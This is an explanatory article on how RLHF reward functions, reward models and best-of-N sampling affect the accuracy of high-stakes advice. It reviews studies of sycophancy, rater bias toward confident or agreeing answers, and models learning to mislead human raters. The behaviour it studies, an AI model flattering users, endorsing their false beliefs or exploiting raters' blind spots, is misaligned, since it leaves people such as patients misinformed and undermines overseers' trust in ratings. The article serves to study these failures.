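# How reward functions affect the accuracy of language model advice when the stakes are high

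## How does a reward function shape the advice a model gives?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic turn these models into assistants, which people ask about symptoms, contracts, debts and other matters on which they then act. Part of the training that produces an assistant uses rewards. The model writes answers, a rule called the reward function scores each one, and the training procedure changes the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Very often the score measures approval, meaning whether a person liked the answer or probably would have.

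Approval and accuracy often go together, because people dislike answers they can see are wrong, but the two can diverge when people can't see the error. Suppose a patient asks an assistant to confirm his belief that he can safely combine two medicines, when the combination is actually dangerous. Whether the assistant corrects him depends on the model's pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

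### From raw text to an assistant

In pretraining, the developer feeds the model text and adjusts it to predict each next token (a word or part of one). Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) puts the text for Claude Opus 5 at more than ten trillion tokens. Nothing at this stage trains the model to answer anyone. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model from Meta. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and an international treaty on plant varieties. Given the patient's message, such a model might produce a reply, a second patient's question, or the rest of an imaginary forum thread. The model may well contain the relevant pharmacology, but nothing has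 yet trained it to use that information to warn the patient.

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model what form an answer should take. People write good replies to sample prompts, and the developer trains the model to imitate them token by token. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with about 40 contractors and some 13,000 training prompts. If knowledgeable writers contradict mistaken customers in a few of the sample replies, the model can learn to do that too.

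In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of copying examples. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a loop in which the developer gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and updates it to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Lambert stresses that, unlike in fine-tuning, the score applies to the whole answer instead of to each next token, and the model also receives evidence about answers to avoid. For the patient's question, some answers will say that the combination is fine and others will tell him not to take the two together. The scores determine which kind becomes more common. When the scores come from a model trained on human judgements, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

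Developers have since expanded the 2022 recipe. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from late 2024, was trained on about a million examples of instruction following, a million pairs of compared answers and ten thousand prompts with checkable solutions. Developers of the leading models of 2026 run many such rounds, and some train separate specialist models first and then merge their skills into one. Human or machine preferences are still part of training. Anthropic, for example, lists preference data from reinforcement learning among the text used to train Claude Opus 5.

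### How comparisons become a score

It is easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one, and most human feedback therefore takes the form of comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues showed each contractor between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs. To turn pairs into scores, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests from 1952. It assigns every answer a hidden strength $p$ and takes the chance that a judge prefers answer $i$ to answer $j$ to be $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. With $p = e^{r}$ this becomes

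$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

where $r$ is the reward. Only the gap between two rewards matters. A gap of zero means a coin toss, a gap of one means that judges pick the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a gap of two means 88%.

The reward model is usually a language model itself, altered to put out a single number where it used to put out text. The developer fits it by minimising, over all recorded pairs, the quantity

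$$-\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_{\text{chosen}}-r_{\text{rejected}})}}$$

which shrinks as the answer that the rater chose pulls ahead of the one that the rater rejected. Once fitted, the model can score answers that no human being has read.

Suppose 73 out of 100 raters prefer a warm reassurance to a blunt warning about the patient's medicines. A well-fitted reward model will then score the reassurance one point higher, whether or not the medicines interact. Lambert points out that the chosen answer in the data is only the best of those shown to the rater, and all of them may be wrong.

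The fitting also loses information about severity. In Anthropic's early work, raters marked their preferences on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, but the developers reduced each mark to "better" or "worse" before training. A pair in which the worse answer could have put someone in hospital therefore counts as much as a pair in which the worse answer was long-winded. Severity affects the scores only to the extent that it makes raters agree more often.

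### What the training maximises, and what holds it back

A model's policy is its probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. The policy before the training step in question is the base policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, reinforcement learning looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

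for each prompt $x$ and answers $y$. The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The number $\beta$ sets the optimisation pressure: the larger it is, the more freely the policy may leave its starting point in pursuit of reward. (Lambert and Ouyang and colleagues put $\beta$ itself in front of the penalty, so a large $\beta$ in their formulas means a tighter restraint.)

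The penalty is there because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in. It learned from a limited set of answers, and a policy that wanders far from them can find text that scores well for no good reason. The exact solution of the problem shows what the two terms do together:

$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose the base policy warns the patient 30% of the time and reassures him 70% of the time, and that warnings score one point higher. With $\beta = 1$, the share of warnings rises to 54%, and with $\beta = 3$, to 90%. If reassurances score one point higher instead, $\beta = 3$ cuts the share of warnings to 2%. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not affect whether it moves towards the truth. Real training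 algorithms only approximate this solution, so the percentages illustrate the objective's effect and do not predict the behavior of any particular model.

Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, a method from 2023, trains the language model directly on the compared pairs. It addresses the same problem and depends on the same preference data.

Best-of-N sampling applies a reward function without training the model. The system draws N answers from the model, scores each one and returns the one with the highest score. Lambert notes that the expensive tiers of commercial chat products often use related techniques. Rejection sampling is similar, but the developer then fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring answers, typically after drawing 10 to 30 or more for each prompt.

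The number N controls how strongly the reward function shapes the answers, as $\beta$ does in training. If a share $U$ of the base policy's answers score no higher than a given answer, and ties are rare, best-of-N multiplies that answer's probability by $N\,U^{N-1}$. With 16 draws, an answer near the very top becomes 16 times as likely, and a median answer becomes about 1/2,000 as likely. Even a small N is therefore a strong filter. If only one answer in five warns the patient, 16 draws will contain at least one warning 97% of the time, and he will see one if the reward function ranks warnings first.

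### Where the scores come from

Paid raters are the classic source of the judgments used to build a reward function. Ouyang and colleagues hired theirs through two contracting firms, screened them and gave them written instructions. The raters had not written most of the prompts they judged, so they had to infer what each user wanted. When helpfulness to the user conflicted with other aims, the researchers put helpfulness first during training, but in their final evaluations they told raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about". The reward and the test therefore followed different priorities. The researchers acknowledged this and said that putting other aims first in training would require design decisions that they left for later. Anthropic's early RLHF work left the criteria even looser. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani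 and colleagues, 2025), a critique of RLHF, quotes Anthropic's admission that crowdworkers mostly interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

Users also supply scores, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and similar reactions. These scores cost almost nothing to collect and come from the people the answers are for, but they are weak evidence that an answer is accurate. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model built on a million conversations with Meta AI, the assistant in Meta's products. A tenth of the conversations had a "love" reaction. High-scoring replies tended to be affectionate, and many were farewells. The researchers concluded that the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones and was suitable only for improving tone.

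An AI judge is a language model that compares or grades answers according to written instructions. Lambert puts the cost of a human comparison at a dollar or more, sometimes over ten dollars, and the cost of an AI comparison at less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human data are noisy but have little bias, while AI judgements are consistent but biased. This rule is fair for matters of taste but less so for matters of fact, because raters who share a false belief about a drug will all err in the same direction, and collecting more ratings from them will not cancel the error.

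A verifiable reward is based on an automatic check instead of opinion, such as comparing the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known result or running code against tests. Shapira and colleagues point out that if a verifiable reward favours wrong answers, somebody has specified the check badly, whereas a reward learned from preferences that favours them may accurately reflect what raters liked. A program could check a yes-or-no answer about two medicines against a database of interactions, but the rest of a good reply, such as what to do if the patient has already taken both, would be harder to check.

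Developers combine several sources of reward. OpenAI says that what it considers includes correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its published rules of behaviour and whether users like the answer, and that the relative weights affect how the model behaves. The other parts of the reward can therefore outweigh accuracy even when accuracy is explicitly included.

### Correctness, ratings and the imitation of ratings

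*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of reward. The oracle reward, $R^{*}$, measures what the developer wants, such as a correct answer. Establishing it usually takes several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive at scale. The human reward, $R^{\text{human}}$, is the rating that individual people give when their time is short. The training reward, $R^{\text{train}}$, is a cheap automatic imitation of those ratings, usually a reward model.

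For the patient's question, $R^{*}$ is the verdict of a panel of pharmacists who have looked up both drugs and asked about his other conditions. $R^{\text{human}}$ is the opinion of a contractor with a few minutes and perhaps no medical training. Wen and colleagues cite earlier research showing that such raters take shortcuts, miss subtle errors and tend to approve of answers that are assertive, long or agreeable. $R^{\text{train}}$ is trained on the contractor's choices, so it has the contractor's weaknesses as well as errors of its own.

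InstructGPT's reward models matched human labelers' preferences about as often as the labelers matched each other's. Its training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In a separate test, reward models predicted the preferences of the labelers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labelers with 69.6% accuracy. These figures measure only how closely $R^{\text{train}}$ matches $R^{\text{human}}$, not how often the labelers were right.

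The two gaps also differ in how much harm they do. If a policy exploits a quirk of the reward model alone, its answers may be gibberish or padding, which a reader can discard. If it exploits a weakness that the reward model copied from people, the answer will mislead both the rater and the user. Wen and colleagues consider the second outcome more dangerous, and they designed their experiments to test whether ordinary RLHF produces it.

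### What makes advice accurate, and its stakes high

Advice can be inaccurate even if every sentence in it is true. An answer to the patient could correctly state the normal dose of each medicine without correcting his mistake. Advice is accurate if it meets four requirements.

- **True statements.** What the answer asserts about the world is so.
- **Corrected premises.** Where the question rests on a false belief, the answer points this out. InstructGPT sometimes failed here, according to Ouyang and colleagues, by not detecting instructions with false premises. When a model endorses a user's false or unsound view, the failure has the name sycophancy.
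- **No dangerous omissions.** The answer contains what the person needs in order to act safely. One set of instructions for AI-written grading criteria, which Lambert reproduces, puts critical facts and safety checks in a class of their own: an answer that leaves one out is invalid.
- **Confidence that matches reliability.** This is calibration. Among the answers that a model gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be right.

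The requirement that assistants be calibrated comes from a 2021 proposal by Anthropic researchers that they should be helpful, honest and harmless. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object that language models can't introspect in the way that honest uncertainty would require. A model may produce "I'm not sure" simply because those words are likely to come next. This is a reason not to read such phrases as reports of an inner state, but calibration is still a usable standard. Anyone can test it from the model's answers alone, by grouping many of them by the confidence they express and counting how many in each group are right.

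Stakes depend more on the person's situation than on the topic. If a pharmacy student asks whether two drugs can be taken together as an exercise, a wrong answer loses them a mark. A patient who asks the same question does so because he cannot check the answer himself, so his satisfaction with it is weak evidence that it is true. A false "yes" may injure him, while "I don't know, ring a pharmacist before you take both" only requires a phone call, although withholding an answer can also harm him if there is no pharmacist to ring. A reward function that records only which of two answers a rater preferred does not account for this difference in harm.

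The outcome of advice becomes clear long after the rating. In the set-up that Ouyang and colleagues used, the model responds to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends. A user may give a thumbs-up seconds after the reply, but an interaction between medicines may take days to appear, and by then the model has already been trained on the score.

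## Do people prefer accurate answers when they rate them?

Raters tend to prefer true answers to false ones, but less strongly than a developer would want. Other qualities, such as agreement with the user or a confident tone, raise ratings at least as much as accuracy does. These tendencies are present in the preference data before anyone trains a model on it.

### What predicts a rater's choice

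Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for the qualities that win comparisons. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers had marked the more helpful answer. GPT-4, an OpenAI model, then compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, which was more polite, and which agreed better with the user's stated or implied views. For each feature $i$, the researchers set $\phi_i$ to +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if answer B did, and 0 if they were level. They then fitted

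$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i}}$$

which is the Bradley-Terry formula with the reward gap split into contributions from named features. The weight $\alpha_i$ gives the pull of feature $i$ when the two answers are otherwise equal. The fitted formula predicted 71.3% of choices that it had not seen, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

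The strongest feature in the main analysis was agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences, but it raised an answer's chance of being preferred only from 50% to about 56%. Authority, empathy and relevance came next, and truthfulness was fifth. When the researchers refitted the formula without some of the data or one of the features, agreement stayed near the top, although authority sometimes ranked above it.

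The ranking's entry for agreement combines two features, agreement with stated views and agreement with implied ones, because the method could not separate them reliably. Combining them makes agreement more likely to rank first. "Truthful" here means that GPT-4 judged the answer truthful, and random errors in its labels would make truth look less important to raters than it was. Because the formula only adds weights together, it can't show whether raters value agreement less when the user is wrong.

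An answer with a 56% chance of winning a comparison has a reward about 0.24 higher than the other answer's. Under the training objective described earlier, with $\beta = 3$, even this small gap doubles the odds of the higher-reward answer.

### When the false answer is well argued

Sharma and colleagues also tested cases in which a truthful answer would contradict the user. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks what the assistant thinks. They sorted the misconceptions into eight difficulty levels by how probable Claude 2, an Anthropic model, rated each claim. Many concern health. The easiest level includes the claim that vaccines are dangerous, and the hardest includes claims about the benefits of moderate wine drinking and the safety of the keto diet.

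Each prompt had three kinds of reply. A bare correction was little more than "I don't think that's right." A full correction explained the mistake. A sycophantic reply argued for the misconception. To make it persuasive, the researchers instructed a model to deceive subtly and applied best-of-N sampling with 4,096 draws.

The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above a one-line correction 95% of the time. The comparison is a little unfair because a one-line correction is a poor answer by most standards, but it shows how poorly a correct verdict scores without an explanation. The sycophantic reply usually lost to a correction with an explanation, though it still won 45% of the time at the hardest level.

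Five crowdworkers then compared each full correction with the sycophantic reply it was paired with, and were not allowed to look anything up. They mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They were judging replies to somebody else, so a wish for flattery is unlikely to explain their mistakes. Some presumably shared the misconception, and others may have thought the false argument was better made.

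The comparison favoured the sycophantic replies, because the researchers had selected them for persuasiveness and had not done the same for the corrections. They call the dataset a proof of concept and concede that some of the "misconceptions" may be true. This problem is greatest at the hardest level, where several claims, such as the one about keto, are matters of degree on which a rater could reasonably agree with the user. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how raters handle skilled, misleading arguments than of how often they err on ordinary answers.

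### Confident answers hide their errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested which errors lower a rater's score, using two groups of crowdworkers. One group checked 900 answers for ten kinds of error, including factual mistakes, repetition and refusal of a reasonable request. The other group scored the same answers from 1 to 5 for overall quality, by whatever standards they thought important. The answers summarised news articles, described products or gave how-to instructions.

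Refusals lowered the overall score the most. Factual errors lowered it much less, even though people in the first group had spotted them. The raters also had trouble judging each quality separately. When the researchers showed them an answer to a different prompt, they rightly marked it down for relevance, but they also rated it less factual, although its statements were no less true than before. A bad first impression apparently affected their other ratings.

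In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and uncertain or authoritative and persuasive. Crowdworkers again marked the errors, and the researchers checked a sample. The table shows the share of answers, excluding refusals, in which the crowdworkers and the researchers each found factual errors.

| Instructed tone | Share with errors, according to crowdworkers | Share with errors, according to the researchers |
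|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors in the authoritative answers about twice as often as in the cautious ones, but crowdworkers flagged errors in the authoritative answers less than a third as often as in the cautious ones. The raters got the order backwards, so a reward model trained on their judgements would learn to favour the least reliable tone. The researchers' figures are rough because they rest on 300 answers spread over five sets of instructions, and the people checking knew the hypothesis. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. Neither point explains why raters flagged fewer errors in the authoritative answers, which contained more of them.

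Answers rated as more assertive also tended to get higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that assertiveness may raise quality scores, but raters may also see better answers as more assertive. Raters gave longer answers higher scores until the answers became repetitive.

### What it costs to say "I'm not sure"

*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined four preference datasets and found that raters penalized expressions of uncertainty but did not reward phrases such as "I'm certain that". Expressions of certainty were slightly more common in the answers that raters rejected (2.95%) than in those they chose (2.72%). Expressions of uncertainty were also more common in rejected answers (5.02% against 4.47%). In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than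 ones that stressed their certainty. The safest style is therefore a plain statement with no comment on its reliability.

These differences are small and may be partly justified. When Zhou and colleagues asked nine models to answer exam questions and express their confidence, 53% of the answers that expressed certainty were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. A rater who marks down hedged answers will therefore often mark down wrong ones.

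A reward model can exaggerate a slight bias in its training data. Zhou and colleagues gave questions about capital cities to an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, which had learned from the same datasets, and varied the phrase that introduced the answer. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and expressions of doubt −1.86. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the gap between plain and doubtful phrasing implies that raters would choose the plain version more than 99% of the time, but the difference in the data was only 9%. The test phrases were short and artificial, and the model's scores may differ less on full answers.

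People use phrases that express certainty or doubt to decide whether to rely on an answer. In the same work, 25 participants saw the opening words of an assistant's answer to an obscure geography question and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements of certainty, so they treated an answer without a hedge as a confident one. When the answer began with a hedge, they chose to look it up about 90% of the time.

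Other groups played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had chosen well. When the hedges reliably marked the wrong answers, players made the right choice 97% of the time. When the assistant worded five wrong answers confidently in the first 20 rounds, players chose correctly in 76% of those rounds, and their success rate rose only to 86% after the wording became reliable. When it instead hedged five correct answers needlessly, the rate was lower at first, at 66%, but then recovered to 98%. Each group had only 25 people, and the stakes were points in a game. Still, the pattern is a problem for anyone training a medical assistant on ratings, because raters mark down the hedges that prompt readers to check an answer.

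### What current reward models have learned

Developers have known about most of these biases for years, and they train newer reward models on more carefully filtered data. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the biases persist in five open reward models. One was the OpenAssistant model, built on an older language model called DeBERTa. The other four, three from the Skywork family and one from the Allen Institute for AI, were at or near the top of a standard ranking of reward models.

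For the test of agreement, the researchers kept only questions on which the reward model scored the right answer highest when the user expressed no opinion. They then added a suggestion from the user to the prompt. Ideally the reward model would still favour the right answer, backing wrong suggestions 0% of the time and right ones 100% of the time.

The researchers tested hedging by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers. A reward model should score a plain correct answer highest, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a plain wrong one lowest. Hedging may therefore reasonably lower a correct answer's score, but never below a wrong answer's. To measure how often hedging caused that error, the researchers calculated how much less often a correct answer outscored a plain wrong one once the hedge was added to the correct answer.

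To test the effect of length, researchers had a model expand correct solutions to school mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to about 477. They then compared how often the original and longer versions beat a wrong solution of ordinary length.

| Reward model | Backs user's wrong answer | Backs user's right answer | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Change in accuracy when the correct answer is long-winded |
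|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (DeBERTa) | 63% | 60% | 9 points | +34 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% | 31 points | −12 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% | 23 points | −14 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | nearly 100% | 23 points | −25 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% | 27 points | −8 points |

The newer models are generally less likely than the old one to favor a mistaken user's answer, but even the best of them still does so in about a quarter of the cases where it initially had the right answer. A high general ranking offers limited protection against errors. Skywork-Llama-8B ranked first, but on the mathematics questions it scored an unhedged wrong answer above a hedged correct one nearly three-quarters of the time.

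The old model rewarded padding so strongly that it barely distinguished correct solutions from wrong ones until the correct ones were longer. The developers of the newer models filtered their data to remove this preference and apparently overcorrected, since these models now penalise correct solutions for being thorough. That could be as harmful as rewarding padding when the advice is about medicines, because the extra words may be the warning about what to do after a missed dose.

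Fein and colleagues could correct some of this without retraining. They found the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates hedged from plain answers and subtracted it. The average penalty for hedging a correct answer then fell from 22.6 points to around zero. A similar correction reduced the length bias. They could not fix the bias toward agreement this way, because corrections that made the models back wrong suggestions less often also made them back right ones less often, or did some other damage. The researchers infer that the models represent agreement together with signals that do indicate quality, which is plausible because users are often right.

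All the test questions had known answers, and most were multiple-choice or mathematical, so the results may not carry over to open-ended advice. They may not carry over to the private reward models of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic either. The base policy and the prompt also affect how often a reward model's preference for agreement makes the assistant more sycophantic, as a later section explains.

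### When the rater is the person seeking advice

The raters in these studies had no personal interest in the answers, but people who ask for advice about their own lives usually do, and they often hope for a particular reply. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) studied people in roughly this position, although it examined approval of their conduct rather than factual errors.

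The researchers first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users said they had done. On general requests for advice, the models did so far more often than the human advisers, who were newspaper columnists and people who had written popular Reddit replies. The summary puts the difference at "50% more", which reads like a ratio. However, the underlying chart gives an average of 47% and labels each model by its difference from a human rate of 39%, so the figure appears to be in percentage points, which would put the models' rate at about 86%. In 2,000 cases from a Reddit forum where the community had voted that the user was at fault, the models told the user they were not at fault 51% of the time.

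Two experiments with 1,604 participants then tested how people respond to such endorsement. In one, 804 people read about a quarrel and imagined being the party the forum had judged to be in the wrong. They received, at random, a reply that affirmed that party's behaviour or one that did not. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their past with a model over eight rounds. The researchers had set the model either to affirm the user or to avoid doing so.

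In both experiments, participants rated the affirming replies about 9% higher in quality, or roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. They trusted the affirming model more and were more willing to use it again. The affirming replies also made them more convinced that they had been right, by two points in the imagined quarrels and one point in the real ones. They became less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Controlling for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI made little difference to these effects.

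The experiments show that people with a stake in the answer rate a reply higher when it says they are right, even when the advice makes them less likely to resolve the quarrel. They don't show that people prefer wrong facts, because a quarrel has no agreed correct answer and a reply can affirm someone without saying anything false. A patient who hopes to hear that his two medicines are safe together has a similar stake, but he also has a strong reason to want the truth, which someone looking for support in an argument may lack. Training includes ratings from people in this position when a developer uses its customers' thumbs-up and thumbs-down as a reward.

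### When accuracy counts for more

Accuracy raises ratings. Truthfulness had a positive weight in the preference data that Sharma and colleagues analysed, and their crowdworkers usually chose the full correction over a well-written falsehood. They did so most reliably on the easier misconceptions, which raters are more likely to know are false. This fits the idea that people reward accuracy when they can recognise it, but the evidence is indirect because the misconceptions differed in more than difficulty.

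Drawing raters' attention to errors may also help. Hosking and colleagues collected overall quality scores from both of their groups and found that the scores followed the errors more closely among raters who had just filled in the error checklist. This may be partly because raters who have just ticked "factually incorrect" feel obliged to give a low score to be consistent. The reason hardly matters for training, as long as the ticked errors are real.

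Raters can miss many factual errors even when they are able to check answers. Sharma and colleagues forbade their crowdworkers to look anything up, but Hosking and colleagues told theirs to use Wikipedia or Google, and these raters still reported factual errors in only 4.3% of ordinary answers, while the researchers found them in 20.3%. Pay may partly explain this. The raters earned 60 pence for checking a pair of answers against the whole list of errors, and median earnings across the experiments were a little over £13 an hour, which suggests about three minutes per pair. Neither experiment compared raters who could check with raters who could not, so we don't know how much being able to check helps. Hosking and colleagues suggest using a selected pool of trained raters with an incentive to be careful.

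## When does optimising a biased reward make a model agree with false beliefs?

Optimising a reward makes a model more sycophantic when the answers it might already give to a mistaken user tend to score higher if they agree with the user than if they correct the user. If raters generally like agreement but score the correction higher on a particular question, training moves the model towards the correction on that question. If the model almost never endorses the false belief before training, even a biased reward has few agreeing answers to reinforce.

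Shapira and colleagues proved this for an idealised form of RLHF and then measured how often public reward models favour agreement. They count an answer as sycophantic only if it endorses a false belief that the user stated or implied. This definition excludes answers that confirm a correct belief and mistakes that the model would have made without any hint from the user.

### How a reward shifts the share of agreeing answers

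The proof starts from the solution given earlier for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, in which training multiplies the base probability of every answer by $e^{\beta r}$. Dividing by $Z$, the average of $e^{\beta r}$ under the base policy, makes the new probabilities add up to one. A $\beta$ of 5 here corresponds to a $\beta$ of 0.2 in papers that put $\beta$ in front of the KL penalty.

Let $A=1$ if an answer endorses the user's false belief and $A=0$ if it does not. The new share of agreeing answers is the average of $A$ under the base policy, with each answer weighted by $e^{\beta r}/Z$. Subtracting the old share leaves a covariance:

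$$P_{\pi^{*}}(A=1)-P_{\text{base}}(A=1)=\frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(A,\,e^{\beta r}\big)$$

A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. So for any $\beta$, sycophancy rises on a prompt exactly when the base policy's answers that agree with the user tend to have higher exponential weights than those that don't.

Since every answer falls into one of two groups, the covariance reduces to a comparison between them. Let $p_1$ be the share of the base policy's answers that agree and $p_0$ the share that do not, and let $m_1$ and $m_0$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ within each group. Then

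$$P_{\pi^{*}}(A=1)-p_1=\frac{p_1\,p_0\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

or, in a form that is easier to use, training multiplies the odds of agreement, $p_1/p_0$, by $m_1/m_0$. The direction of the change depends only on which of the two averages is larger. Its size in percentage points also depends on $p_1p_0$, which is greatest when the base policy is evenly split and close to zero when it nearly always gives the same kind of answer. A model that sticks to what it knows, whatever the user thinks, has little room to drift.

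### A worked example

Suppose that raters compare answers to the patient who believes his two medicines are safe together, and that in every comparison between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, they prefer the agreeing answer with a probability of 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap is then $\ln(0.6/0.4)=\ln 1.5$, or about 0.405. Because all agreeing answers have the same reward in this example, as do all correcting ones, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $1.5^{\beta}$, which is 1.5 at $\beta=1$ and about 7.6 at $\beta=5$.

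| Raters' preference | Agreement in base policy | Agreement at β = 1 | Agreement at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% for the agreeing answer | 20% | 27.3% | 65.5% |
| 60% for the agreeing answer | 1% | 1.5% | 7.1% |
| 60% for the correcting answer | 20% | 14.3% | 3.2% |

In the top row, optimising for the raters' mild preference for agreement turns a model that usually corrects the patient into one that usually reassures him. At $\beta=5$, the model agrees more often than the raters preferred agreement. A base policy that agrees 1% of the time ends up agreeing 7.1% of the time, so seven times as many patients receive the false reassurance. The bottom row shows that optimisation also amplifies a preference for the truth.

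Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule, except that only the ranking of the answers matters, not the size of the reward gap. The shift in agreement is $N$ times the covariance between $A$ and $U^{N-1}$, where $U$ is the share of the base policy's answers that score no higher than the given one. If every agreeing answer outscores every correction, taking the best of five draws from a base policy that agrees 20% of the time returns an agreeing answer 67% of the time, whether the gap is 0.4 or 0.004. In practice the two groups' scores overlap, so agreement rises more slowly as $N$ grows.

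### From raters' comparisons to the reward gap

When $\beta$ is small, $e^{\beta r}$ is close to $1+\beta r$, and the comparison of exponential averages becomes a comparison of ordinary ones. Agreement rises if the mean reward gap

$$\Delta=\mathbb{E}[r\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[r\mid A=0]$$

is positive. Shapira and colleagues trace this gap to the preference data through what they call mixed pairs, in which a rater compares an agreeing answer with a correcting one. A comparison between two agreeing answers shows which is better written, but it carries no information about whether raters favour agreement. For each mixed pair, take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, and average over all such pairs:

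$$B=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{P(\text{agreeing answer preferred})}{1-P(\text{agreeing answer preferred})}\right]$$

If the raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the reward model learns from unlimited data, $B$ equals $\Delta$. Real choices don't follow the model exactly. For example, the margins by which raters prefer one answer to a second and the second to a third may not add up to the margin between the first and the third. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which $B$ is 0.316 but the fitted gap is −0.066. They also prove that if the bias is large enough, the gap is positive even when the fit is poor. In the patient's example, if all preference probabilities on mixed pairs lie between 10% and 90%, the gap is certain to be positive if the fitted probabilities are off by less than about 3.6 percentage points on average.

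The example assumed a 60% preference for agreement on every mixed pair because an overall win rate of 60% does not determine whether the mean reward gap favours agreement. Suppose that four-fifths of the agreeing answers are smooth reassurances that beat any correction 75% of the time, while the rest are so crude that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement still wins 60% of the comparisons. But the log-odds for the crude answers are about −4.6, which pulls the average down to −0.04, so the mean reward gap slightly favours correction.

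That gap predicts the direction of change only under very weak optimisation, so a developer would be wrong to treat it as a sign of safety. At $\beta=1$, the smooth reassurances gain so much weight that agreement rises from 20% to 38%, and the crude answers that made the average look safe have mostly disappeared.

Unusually high-scoring answers can also work in the patient's favour. If every agreeing answer scores 1, one correction in twenty scores 4 and the other corrections score 0, agreement has the higher average score. The frequency of agreement rises from 20% to 24% at $\beta=0.5$, but falls to about 1% at $\beta=2$, where the model mostly gives the corrections that score 4. Under strong optimisation pressure, the highest-scoring answers of each kind matter more than the typical ones.

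Shapira and colleagues conjecture, without testing it, that bias will be greater when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person is more likely than other raters to hold the mistaken belief.

### How often do reward models favour agreement?

To measure the gap, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set, in versions where the user leans towards an answer or challenges the assistant's first reply. They generated 128 candidate answers for each prompt, instructing the model to support the user's position in 64 and to put factual accuracy first in the other 64. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, then scored the candidates.

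The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The rate was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged a previous reply with "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested an answer. The reward models therefore scored corrections higher on most prompts, and optimising against them should make a model less sycophantic there. On about a third of prompts, though, training would push the model towards agreeing with the user's false belief.

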